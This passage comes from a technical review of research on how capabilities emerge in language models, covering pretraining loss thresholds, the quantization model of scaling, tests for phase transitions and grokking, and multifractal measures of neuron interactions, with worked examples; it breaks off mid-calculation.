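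A shared text makes the numbers comparable, but it does not give every model the same threshold. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how the loss on general text relates to the loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. The relationship followed a shifted power law,

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

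where the two E terms are the lowest losses that a model could reach with that training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, even when the researchers measured every model's loss on the same text. Even the original and deduplicated versions of the Pile gave slightly different curves, so a threshold from one set of Pythia models may not transfer exactly to the other.

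Other design choices mattered less. Once Mayilvahanan and colleagues converted losses to bits per byte, the tokenizer had only a minor effect, and model size and optimizer settings had little or none. The curves for Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model) were also very close. This supports Du and colleagues' claim about equal loss and extends it to an architecture they had not tested. Neither group tested every important design, though, and Du and colleagues leave open whether the claim holds for models that route each token through only some of their weights.

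*LLMs on the Line* measures the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy, so it does not test the threshold. In one example, Mamba never rises above chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers follows the power law throughout. For some models, the fit is worst at high loss, typically early in training, when capabilities such as copying first appear.

### Models with equal loss and different capabilities

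Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced models that had the same loss but performed differently. They used artificial text from known random processes, such as a grammar with random rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. They usually tested each trained model by training a small classifier on its hidden states to recover facts about how a sentence was generated, such as the grammatical symbol at a given point in its structure.

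The table shows results for text from the random grammar, on which the lowest possible loss is 3.196.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model has 235 million weights, like the standard one, but the researchers added a training objective meant to worsen its performance on later tasks without changing its loss. The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. A model's loss therefore does not determine what its hidden states contain.

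Under ordinary training, too, accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped improving. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones at almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the type of text.

Liu, Xie and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian tracked these differences. The trace sums how sharply the loss curves upwards in every direction around the current weights. A low value means that the loss surface is flat, so small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. On a third task, the standard model had an estimated trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had 19.3 and 50.2%. They argue that the weights keep changing after the loss reaches its minimum, because the hidden word remains uncertain and each batch of text pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. They prove that under certain assumptions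 this noise gradually moves the weights towards flatter regions.

Du and colleagues reply that large language models are far from their lowest possible loss, and that they tested models by prompting, without further training. Both points limit what the counterexamples show about ordinary pretraining. Even a small model that has stopped improving after trillions of tokens has probably run out of capacity before matching the true probabilities of the text. However, the artificial experiments show that an internal measure can contain information about capabilities that is missing from the loss.

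*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides similar evidence from models trained on natural language. Some models first trained on one of two kinds of synthetic data, strings of nested brackets or patterns from simulated grids of cells, and then on natural language for 5,000 steps. Both kinds led to a lower final loss than training on language from the start, but their effect on emergent capabilities varied with the capability and the kind of data. A lower loss therefore did not bring forward every capability alike. The researchers say they need a larger sample to draw firm conclusions. Du and colleagues' claim also assumes that all the models learn from the same data, and the synthetic stage meant that these did not.

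The relationship between loss and capability can also be irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code.

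Details of the test also affected the results. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but clearly improved in another that used a different number of answer choices. The second study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

Not all of these irregularities contradict Du and colleagues, who asked whether models of different sizes share a curve, while Lourie, Hu and Cho asked whether researchers can extrapolate one. Models could share a curve that rises and falls, and the threshold account predicts a sudden improvement at one loss. Erratic scores are a more serious problem because models with nearly the same loss then perform differently, although small test sets could cause some of the scatter. Lourie, Hu and Cho agree that models with equal loss tend to perform alike, but consider the relationship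 "far from absolute".

### How a smooth average can hide many jumps

If some capabilities appear at particular losses, one might expect bumps in the loss curve when they do. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why the curve can stay smooth. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first. The share of tokens that need the kth skill follows a power law,

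$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where the zeta function ζ makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, every token needs exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss from b to a. After a model has learned n skills, its average loss is approximately

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a smooth power law in n, although every skill arrived in a single step. As an example, take α = 1, b = 3 and a = 1.

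| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next skill | Fall on tokens that need that skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.784 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.116 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.012 | 0.00012 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.0000012 | 2 |

Each new skill raises the probability of the correct token from 0.05 to 0.37 wherever the skill applies. By the hundredth skill, the resulting drop in average loss is too small to see.

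The model could also explain loss thresholds. If all language models learn the same skills in the same order, the loss of a language model determines how many skills it has learned, and therefore which ones. Two language models with equal loss then have the same skills whatever their size, and a capability that depends on the kth skill appears when the loss falls to L_k. A capability that needs several skills appears only once the rarest of them has been learned. Changing the training data changes how often each skill is useful, which moves the threshold. The model doesn't by itself explain why exams and maths problems share a threshold, but they may depend on the same rare skill.

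Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets these assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed level, then dropped and levelled off again. These drops happened at different times, while the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

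Real language fits the idea of discrete skills less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or that learning is gradual and there are no discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

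"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for skills by grouping tokens on which the smallest Pythia model's loss had similar gradients, which means that similar changes to the weights would improve the predictions. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 from Pythia's loss curve. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

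The evidence supports the theoretical model better on the order in which skills are learned than on the speed. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that tasks emerged in a similar order across language models. The mean rank correlation was still 0.79 when they required 80% accuracy at three successive checkpoints. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theoretical model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn, which may be wrong for the adaptive optimizers that developers use.

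Researchers can also look for hidden jumps in an actual run. Kangaslahti and colleagues start from the fact that the change in loss between two nearby checkpoints is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. They divide the weight change into perpendicular directions b, so that the change in loss on an example x becomes a sum:

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle + \text{a correction for curvature}$$

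Here ∇L(x) is the gradient and Δθ is the change in the weights. The directions are those in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. Adding up one term of the sum over training gives a loss curve for one example in one direction. The researchers then group examples whose curves change together.

One test of the method used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position (units, tens and so on). Grouping them by the curves for single directions also identified the examples that required carrying. One digit of a sum can depend on several skills learned at different times, so a jump may not be visible even in the loss on a single token.

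The method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the date alone does not show that the learning was sudden. The method also discards directions that do not lower the loss between the first and last checkpoints, so a developer would have to finish the training run before analysing it.

Parts of what looks like one capability can also appear at different times. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of five-number vectors, each following its own hidden rule. They cut several sequences into segments, mixed them, and put a label before each segment to show which sequence it belonged to. When a label came up again, the model had to resume that sequence. It had to use the label to predict the first vector after it, but from the second vector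 onwards it could recognise the sequence from the vector it had just seen.

The models learned to continue a sequence much earlier in training than they learned to resume one from its label, and Daniels and colleagues found that separate circuits were responsible. Models of several sizes learned to resume a sequence at about the same loss on new data, which supports the threshold account in a setting very unlike exams. That loss is a squared error, so it cannot be compared with 2.2. In OLMo checkpoints, Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap on a translation task between learning to predict the first token of an answer and learning to predict the second, so the threshold for translation depends on which token researchers score.

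### Predicting a capability and explaining it

The loss account is most useful for predicting when a model will gain a capability that another model trained on the same data already has. Researchers can measure the loss at which the first model gained the capability and use a scaling law to estimate when the second will reach that loss. They do not need to know why loss predicts the capability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use models of 4 to 268 million weights to decide where a transformer's normalisation layers should go. They compare only pretraining loss, assuming that lower loss means better capabilities when the data is held fixed.

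Predicting a capability that no model has yet shown is much harder. While scores are at chance, the curve of score against loss is flat and doesn't show where the threshold lies. Before any of Du and colleagues' models reached a loss of 2.2, their MMLU scores would have been equally consistent with a threshold of 2.2, a threshold of 1.8 or no threshold. Du and colleagues write that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all of a model's abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text, which would show when models learn it relative to other skills, but this requires identifying the skill in advance.

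To explain why a capability emerges at a particular loss, researchers would have to identify what changes inside the model. The loss cannot show this, because it averages over every mechanism that helps to predict text. The formation of induction heads does leave a visible bump in the loss curve, but researchers still had to examine the attention heads to learn what caused it. The adversarial models of Liu, Xie and colleagues also show that training can change what a model's hidden states are useful for without changing its loss.

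To test whether an internal measure adds information about capabilities beyond the loss, researchers could compute it for two models of different sizes trained on the same data, at checkpoints with equal loss. If the models have the same capabilities but different values of the measure, the measure probably reflects size or training time. It adds information if it distinguishes models with equal loss but different capabilities, as the trace of the Hessian did on artificial text.

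## What would make a change in training a phase transition

Researchers often call a sudden gain during training a phase transition. The term is informative only if it means more than a steep curve. In physics, it implies that many parts of a system change together at a critical value of some condition, and that the change is sharper in larger systems. Researchers can test networks for both properties.

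### Control parameters, order parameters and system size

The control parameter is the condition that an experimenter varies, such as the temperature when boiling water. An order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes the states on either side of the transition, such as the density of water, which drops suddenly when the liquid turns to vapour. Finding a good order parameter usually takes some prior understanding of the system, and a network with billions of weights has no obvious candidate.

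The laws that govern the individual parts are smooth, so a jump needs explaining. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give the standard argument. In a system with d parts, the probability that the order parameter has the value Φ is roughly

$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$$

where S is a smooth function that does not depend on d. The system spends nearly all its time near the lowest point of S. As the control parameter changes, S changes shape gradually, and a second low point may become lower than the first. If it is lower by δ, the system is about e^(dδ) times as likely to be in the second state as in the first. For the probability of the second state to rise from 10% to 90%, δ has to change by about 4.4/d. With 10 parts that is 0.44, which makes for a gradual change. A glass of water has about 10²⁵ molecules, and the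 change is then far too narrow to measure.

Only an infinitely large system has a true jump. A steep curve at one size is therefore weak evidence for a phase transition, which is why physicists compare several sizes.

### First-order transitions, continuous transitions and crossovers

In a first-order transition, the two low points are already separate when they become equally low, and the order parameter jumps from one to the other. Both states can exist side by side, as when droplets form in a vapour. A barrier between the low points can keep a system in its old state after the new one has become more favourable. For example, pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, although ice melts at 0 °C. The system then changes at a different point depending on whether the control parameter is rising or falling, which is called hysteresis.

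In a continuous (or second-order) transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. Iron becomes magnetic this way as it cools below about 770 °C. As the system nears the critical point, distant parts of it become correlated, fluctuations grow very large, and it takes longer to settle after a disturbance.

Fluctuations grow before a continuous phase transition, which gives warning of it, but a large system can show few signs that a first-order transition is approaching.

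A steep change may also be a smooth crossover, which stays rounded however large the system is. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, set out a sequence of tests for telling a transition from a crossover. They begin by checking whether the change sharpens as the system grows. They then calculate a version of the Binder cumulant,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4 \rangle}{3\,\langle m^2 \rangle^2}$$

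where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean averages over repeated runs. This ratio has no units, and at a critical point it should have the same value at every size, so the curves for different sizes should cross there. The next test is whether the peak in the fluctuations keeps growing with size, as in a transition, or levels off, as in a crossover. Only if the system passes these tests do they ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

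### Training time as the control parameter

A physicist studying boiling can set a temperature, wait for the water to settle, and measure it before moving on to the next temperature. Researchers cannot do the same with training time, because a network at step 5,000 is still changing and has not settled into a state determined by that step.

A system can undergo a phase transition while out of equilibrium. Birds in a flock use energy constantly, and physicists still study the transition between disordered and collective flight. But they typically hold a condition such as the density of the flock constant until its behaviour is steady. When a system changes while every condition stays constant, time is not the control parameter. Pure water at −5 °C may stay liquid for an hour and then freeze within seconds. Temperature controls this phase transition, and the hour is just how long the water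 took to get over the barrier to freezing. Similarly, the step at which a sudden gain appears in training could just be when the network found a solution that had long been favourable.

| Signature | How physicists test for it | With training time as the control parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper change in larger systems | Repeat the experiment at several sizes | Possible, by training models of several sizes |
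| Fluctuations that grow with size | Repeat the measurement many times near the critical point | Possible with many random seeds, but hard to interpret |
| Two states side by side | Look for two separate groups of values | Possible, by comparing neurons or runs |
| Slow recovery near the critical point | Disturb the system and time its return | No direct equivalent, because there is no settled state to return to |
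| Hysteresis | Raise the control parameter, then lower it | Impossible, because training steps only add up |

Fluctuations are hard to interpret because runs differ in timing. If a score jumps from 0 to 1 in every run, but at slightly different steps, the variance across runs is zero before the first jump, reaches 0.25 when half the runs have jumped, and returns to zero after the last. This peak appears in models of any size and shows only that the runs jumped at different times.

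Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing a control parameter they can hold constant, such as the amount of training data or the noise in the weight updates, and training each network until it stops changing. The result describes how the final network depends on data or noise, so researchers need a further argument to apply it to successive checkpoints.

### How the axis and the metric change the shape of a curve

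Papers on training often use a logarithmic axis for the steps, which suits Pythia's early checkpoints at powers of two. On such an axis, a gradual improvement can look like a step. Consider a score that follows

$$s(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

This curve has no threshold. It rises fastest at step 0 and slows from then on. With τ = 5,000, it has the following values at steps equally spaced on a logarithmic axis.

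| Step | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The score reaches 10% at 0.105τ and 90% at 2.30τ, which is 21.9 times as many steps, or 1.34 factors of ten. A logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000 covers 5.16 factors of ten, so the rise takes up about a quarter of the plot, after a long flat stretch. The rise looks steepest at step 5,000, although by then the improvement per step has fallen to 37% of its initial rate.

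A linear axis can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If τ is 500, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 1,100 steps, less than 1% of Pythia's training run, and looks like a vertical line at the left edge of the plot.

Dividing the step at which a measure completes 90% of its rise by the step at which it completes 10% gives a ratio that does not depend on the axis. For the curve above, the ratio is 21.9 whatever the value of τ. If it fell towards 1 as models got larger, that would be evidence of sharpening, provided that researchers kept the metric fixed. If s(t) is the probability of each correct token, scoring ten-token answers by exact match lowers the ratio from 21.9 to 2.9 even though the model is the same.

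### Grokking as a function of noise and data

The most careful claims concern grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, but its accuracy on held-out examples stays low until much later, then rises quickly. Researchers often study grokking with modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face with p hours.

Rubin and colleagues developed a theory of grokking for networks with one hidden layer and tested it on networks that had to imitate a target function with a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between one hidden neuron's weights and the weights that define the target. The control parameter is

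$$u = \frac{n^2 \sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}$$

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the width of the hidden layer, σ² the strength of the noise in training and σₐ² a setting for the size of the output weights. More data or less noise raises u. According to the theory, S(Φ) has a single lowest point at zero overlap until u reaches about 30.2, when two more, near +1 and −1, become equally low. Some neurons then specialise in the target while the others do not, like droplets in a vapour. If u rises far enough, all of them specialise.

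Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, with added noise, until they reached equilibrium. With their settings, u reaches 30.2 when σ² is about 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part of the target near that point. The change became sharper as the researchers scaled up the width, the inputs and the data together. Few claims about neural networks rest on a transition point that researchers can calculate from theory and check by experiment.

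The connection between this transition and grokking is the weakest part of the argument. The control parameter is noise or data, so the theory does not describe a sudden change in time. The calculation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and held-out performance, which defines grokking. However, they report that the same specialisation occurs with finite datasets, where the gap exists. The main text does not report a test for hysteresis.

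They also suggest that a few neurons with unusual weights could show that a network is close to grokking, which would provide an internal measure that changes before the capability appears. However, in their theory, such neurons are exponentially rarer before the transition in larger systems, so the warning would be weakest in the largest networks.

Bi and colleagues applied their sequence of tests to small transformers that learned addition modulo p. Their control parameter is the fraction of the p² possible sums that appear in the training data, and their measure of system size is p. They argue that changing a network's width or depth produces a different kind of system, whereas increasing p enlarges the same task. By this standard, Pythia's eight models would be different kinds of system rather than one system at eight sizes.

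Their order parameter describes the hidden states for a set of held-out sums. They find the five directions in which these states vary most, then take the logarithm of the variance along those five divided by the variance along all the others. The result is 0 if the top five account for half the variance and 2.2 if they account for 90%. It rises as the hidden states come to vary mainly along a few directions.

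The first experiment covered 13 prime values of p and 10 training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. The change in the order parameter became sharper as p increased, and the Binder curves crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. In a second experiment, with six values of p up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, the curves crossed at 0.418, and the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019. In both experiments, a power of p fitted the peak in the fluctuations better than a curve that levels off. The difference in AIC, a score for comparing fits, was 11.4 in the first and 16.8 in the second, which is strong evidence for the power of p by the usual standards.

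Bi and colleagues could not tell which type of transition it was. At the two largest values of p, the Binder cumulant's minimum was negative, which suggests a first-order transition. But if two states coexisted, the runs should have fallen into two separate groups, and they did not.

The case against a crossover is good but depends on a narrow comparison. The second experiment has only six sizes, and the researchers tested only one formula for a curve that levels off. They also kept the network's width at 128 while p grew to 397, so the network's limited capacity might affect the result at larger p. If grokking takes longest near the critical fraction, some runs may not have finished within the limit of 40,000 steps, and part of the boundary would then be an effect of that limit. Even if the result holds, it concerns whether a network learns addition from a given share of the sums, and doesn't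 show that the change during any one run is a phase transition.

### Changes in what language models write

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for transitions in Pythia during training. They use a looser definition that counts any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour, and their method needs no order parameter chosen in advance. It compares the text a model produces at neighbouring values of a control parameter. The score is 0 if an ideal classifier could not tell the two sets of text apart and 1 if it always could. As a check, they asked an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B whether different numbers were larger than 42, and the score peaked at 42, as it should.

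For the training analysis, Arnold and colleagues used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and sampled 1,536 ten-token continuations of each prompt at each checkpoint. When they compared groups of six checkpoints on either side of each point, the score peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000, or about 168 billion tokens. The distribution of the weights in one layer also changed quickly around that time. Comparing single checkpoints gave sharp peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 for very short prompts such as "I" or "?". But each time, the output changed at one checkpoint and then returned almost to its previous state. They conclude that these sharp peaks do not mark phase transitions. A researcher looking for an onset could easily have mistaken one for a lasting change.

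The main weakness is that a peak shows a rapid change but does not show its cause or whether it would sharpen in a larger model. For example, when the prompt was just a number, every Pythia model tested had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokenizer starts splitting numbers into two tokens there. Arnold and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a trained model's choice of words is. One of the resulting peaks also appeared in a simple model that picks each word by its overall frequency. The words in that model do not interact, so the peak cannot be evidence of collective behaviour, and Arnold and colleagues say it may be better described as a crossover.

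*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) gives stronger evidence for a transition in temperature. It measures correlations within generated text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the total correlation diverged at low temperatures and levelled off at high ones. Researchers can hold temperature constant or vary it in either direction, which makes it a much better control parameter than training time. But this transition is in how a model generates text, so it does not explain how a model acquires a capability.

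*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) claims that a phase transition occurs over the course of training. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text, divided it into words and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of the correct words started to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked. The loss curves showed no matching change.

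Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the variance of the number of correct words per 21-word window, divided by the mean. This ratio is 1 for independent random events that can occur any number of times. For correct words it started near 1 and fell below 1, while the same ratio for incorrect words started below 1 and rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a reorganisation of how the model uses words.

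However, any model that gradually makes fewer errors will show the same reversal. A window always contains 21 words. If each is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to mean is therefore 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. As q rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.2 to 0.9 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong's second statistic, the distance between the word counts and a Poisson distribution, also changes with q, so its agreement with the first is weak support for a phase transition.

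This arithmetic does not account for everything Hong and Hong found. The ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the proposed transition, when the variety of errors peaked. They compare this setback to a system crossing a barrier in a first-order transition. But a brief drop in q would have the same effect on the ratio, and a model's output can temporarily get worse for many reasons.

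They also stress that the change is visible on a linear axis, so its abruptness is not an artifact of a logarithmic axis, though it could still be an artifact of something else. They describe their sampling as greedy, so the model always outputs its most probable character. A small change in probabilities can then switch the output abruptly, as can happen with multiple-choice accuracy. They study one model size and leave tests of scaling, slowing and hysteresis to future work.

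### Self-organisation and self-organised criticality

The physicist Hermann Haken defined a self-organising system as one that develops an overall order without direct outside guidance (quoted in Marín, 2025, *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*). A flock of birds is an example. Researchers who apply multifractal measures to the interactions between neurons use the idea to describe training. A self-organising system need not be at a critical point or have passed through a phase transition.

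Self-organised criticality is a much stronger claim, that a system drives itself to a critical point and stays there. Iron is critical only if someone sets the right temperature. In the standard example, grains of sand fall slowly onto a pile. The pile gets steeper until a single grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size, and avalanches keep it from getting much steeper, so nobody has to adjust the slope. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, so small ones are common and very large ones are rare but possible.

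A power law alone is not evidence of criticality. In Michaud and colleagues' model, which has no critical point, the loss follows a power law because some skills are useful more often than others. To show self-organised criticality in training, researchers would need to find signs of a critical point and show that networks reach it from a wide range of settings.

Gokden (2026), in *PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality*, makes the claim for language models with an unusual attention mechanism based on power laws. He trained ten models with 110 million weights each, varying the maximum learning rate (which scales the weight updates) and the number of warm-up steps over which the rate rises to it. His order parameter measures how much certain internal values of a trained model differ between repeated runs on 100 film reviews. He reports that models with a value near zero do better on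 reasoning benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that they are critical.

But the models did not reach the critical point by themselves. The experimenter had to choose the right combination of learning rate and warm-up steps, just as iron has to be brought to the right temperature. With a maximum learning rate of 0.0008, Gokden classes a model as near-critical with 4,000 warm-up steps and as below critical with 2,000. He also writes that models which fail to acquire reasoning produce random tokens, so the order parameter may only distinguish training runs that worked from runs that failed. Because all ten models are the same size, the experiment cannot test whether anything sharpens or diverges with size.

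Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, varied the size of their networks. They trained three-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and drew a graph linking neurons whose activities were strongly correlated. Within about 100 training iterations, many neurons joined one large connected group, which later shrank. A measure of fluctuations peaked at the same time, and the size of the largest group grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the network. Liu and Wang interpret this as a continuous phase transition, similar to the one in random graphs when a large connected group first forms. In the final networks, the number of links per neuron followed a power law over a limited range, which they describe as nearly critical.

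The comparison with random graphs has a problem. At the critical point of a standard random graph with M nodes, the largest group grows only as M^(2/3), and growth in proportion to M is typical of graphs already past that point. A more serious problem is that the transition gradually disappears in larger networks. Liu and Wang suggest that larger networks use more of their neurons for the task, so the large group persists to the end of training. That may be correct, but a phase transition should become sharper with size. These networks are also tiny compared with even the smallest Pythia model.

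## How multifractal statistics of neuron interactions are computed

If training is a form of self-organisation, we might be able to detect it with a statistic of the whole network, without finding individual circuits. In *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2025) propose such a statistic, calculated from a model's weights alone. Their method, NeuroMFA, treats the network as a graph and measures how closely each neuron's neighbours cluster around it. It reduces each checkpoint to a curve, the multifractal spectrum, and then to a single score that they call the degree of emergence.

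### Fractal dimension and multifractals

Cutting a line into pieces a third as long gives 3 pieces. Cutting a square into squares with sides a third as long gives 9. In both cases the number of pieces N depends on the scaling factor ε as

$$N = \varepsilon^{-D}, \qquad D = \frac{\ln N}{\ln (1/\varepsilon)}$$

where D is the dimension. The same formula gives fractional values for some shapes. The Koch curve is a jagged line made of four copies of itself, each a third as long. The Cantor set is what remains of a line after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

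| Shape | Copies at one third of the size | Dimension D |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor set | 2 | 0.63 |
| Line | 3 | 1 |
| Koch curve | 4 | 1.26 |
| Square | 9 | 2 |

Another way to find D is to start from one point and count how much of the shape lies within a radius r. Doubling the radius takes in twice as much of a line and four times as much of a flat surface, so the count follows

$$N(r) \sim r^{D}$$

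This version also works for networks, which have distances between their nodes but no shape to cut up.

Describing a multifractal takes more than one exponent. Suppose we spread a mass of 1 over the Cantor set by repeatedly splitting each piece's mass between its two remaining thirds. If the split is always equal, then after k steps every piece has a length of 3⁻ᵏ and a mass of 2⁻ᵏ, so the mass equals the length to the power 0.63 everywhere. If the left third always gets 70% and the right third 30%, the leftmost piece has a mass of 0.7ᵏ, which is its length to the power 0.32. The exponent is 1.10 for the rightmost piece and somewhere in between for the others.

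Mathematicians call this local power the Lipschitz–Hölder exponent, α. The multifractal spectrum f(α) shows how common each value of α is. In the Cantor example, f(α) is the dimension of the set of places with exponent α. *Exploring Neuron Interactions and Emergence in LLMs* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Cantor sets. The spectrum of the uniform set is a single point, while that of the uneven set is a bell-shaped curve. With the 70/30 split, the curve peaks at α = 0.71.

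### From weights to distances

To apply this to a language model, the researchers need distances between neurons. They draw an edge from each neuron to each neuron in the next layer and give it a length of 1/|w|, where w is the weight of the connection. A strong connection is therefore short, whether its weight is positive or negative. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a weight of −0.367 becomes a length of 2.725 and a weight of 0.226 becomes 4.425, so the neuron with the negative weight is closer.

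The distance between neurons i and j is the length of the shortest path between them, plus a penalty that depends on the number of edges in the path:

$$d_{ij} = \min_{P(i,j)} \left( \sum_{(u,v)\in P(i,j)} \frac{1}{|w_{uv}|} \right) + \lambda\,|P(i,j)|^{\gamma}$$

Here P(i,j) is a path from i to j and |P(i,j)| is its number of edges. The researchers set λ to 1 and γ to 5, so the penalty adds 1 to the distance for a path with one edge, 32 for two edges and 243 for three. The 2024 version of the method used 1/|w| without the penalty and removed weak connections with a cutoff.

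A neuron's neighbours are all the neurons within some threshold distance:

$$\mathcal{N}(v_i) = \{\, v_j : d_{ij} \le d_{\text{threshold}} \,\}$$

This definition allows neighbours several layers away, but Xiao and colleagues count only neurons in the next layer when they work out how much computation is needed. The only path from a neuron to each of these is a single edge, so the distance is 1/|w| + 1.

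Even one layer of a large model has millions of weights, so the researchers sample 64 neurons per layer and keep only the connections between them. They repeat this ten times and average the results. Their layers are smaller than transformer layers. Their graph of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, which has 16 transformer layers, contains 7,232 sampled neurons, or 113 layers of 64, which is seven per transformer layer plus one. A sample includes about one in a thousand of the weights in a matrix that connects 2,048 neurons to another 2,048.

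Xiao and colleagues argue that sampling does not affect the estimated dimension. If a sample keeps the same share k of the neighbours at every distance, then

$$\ln N'(r) = \ln\big(k\,N(r)\big) = \ln N(r) + \ln k$$

so a plot of ln N against ln r moves up or down but keeps its slope. This holds well when the counts are large. A neuron with 20 especially close neighbours among 2,048 would have, on average, only 0.6 of them in a sample of 64, so most samples would miss a large part of its strongest connections.

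### One neuron worked by hand

Starting from a neuron i, the method increases the radius r and counts how many neighbours it has reached:

$$N_i(r) = \sum_{v_j \in \mathcal{N}(v_i)} \mathbf{1}\{d_{ij} \le r\}$$

The symbol **1** is 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Weight | Distance r = 1/\|w\| + 1 | N(r) | ln r | ln N(r) |
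|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 4 | 3.04 | 1.39 |

The neuron's fractal dimension is the slope of the straight line that best fits ln N against ln r. With bars for averages over the m distances, least squares gives

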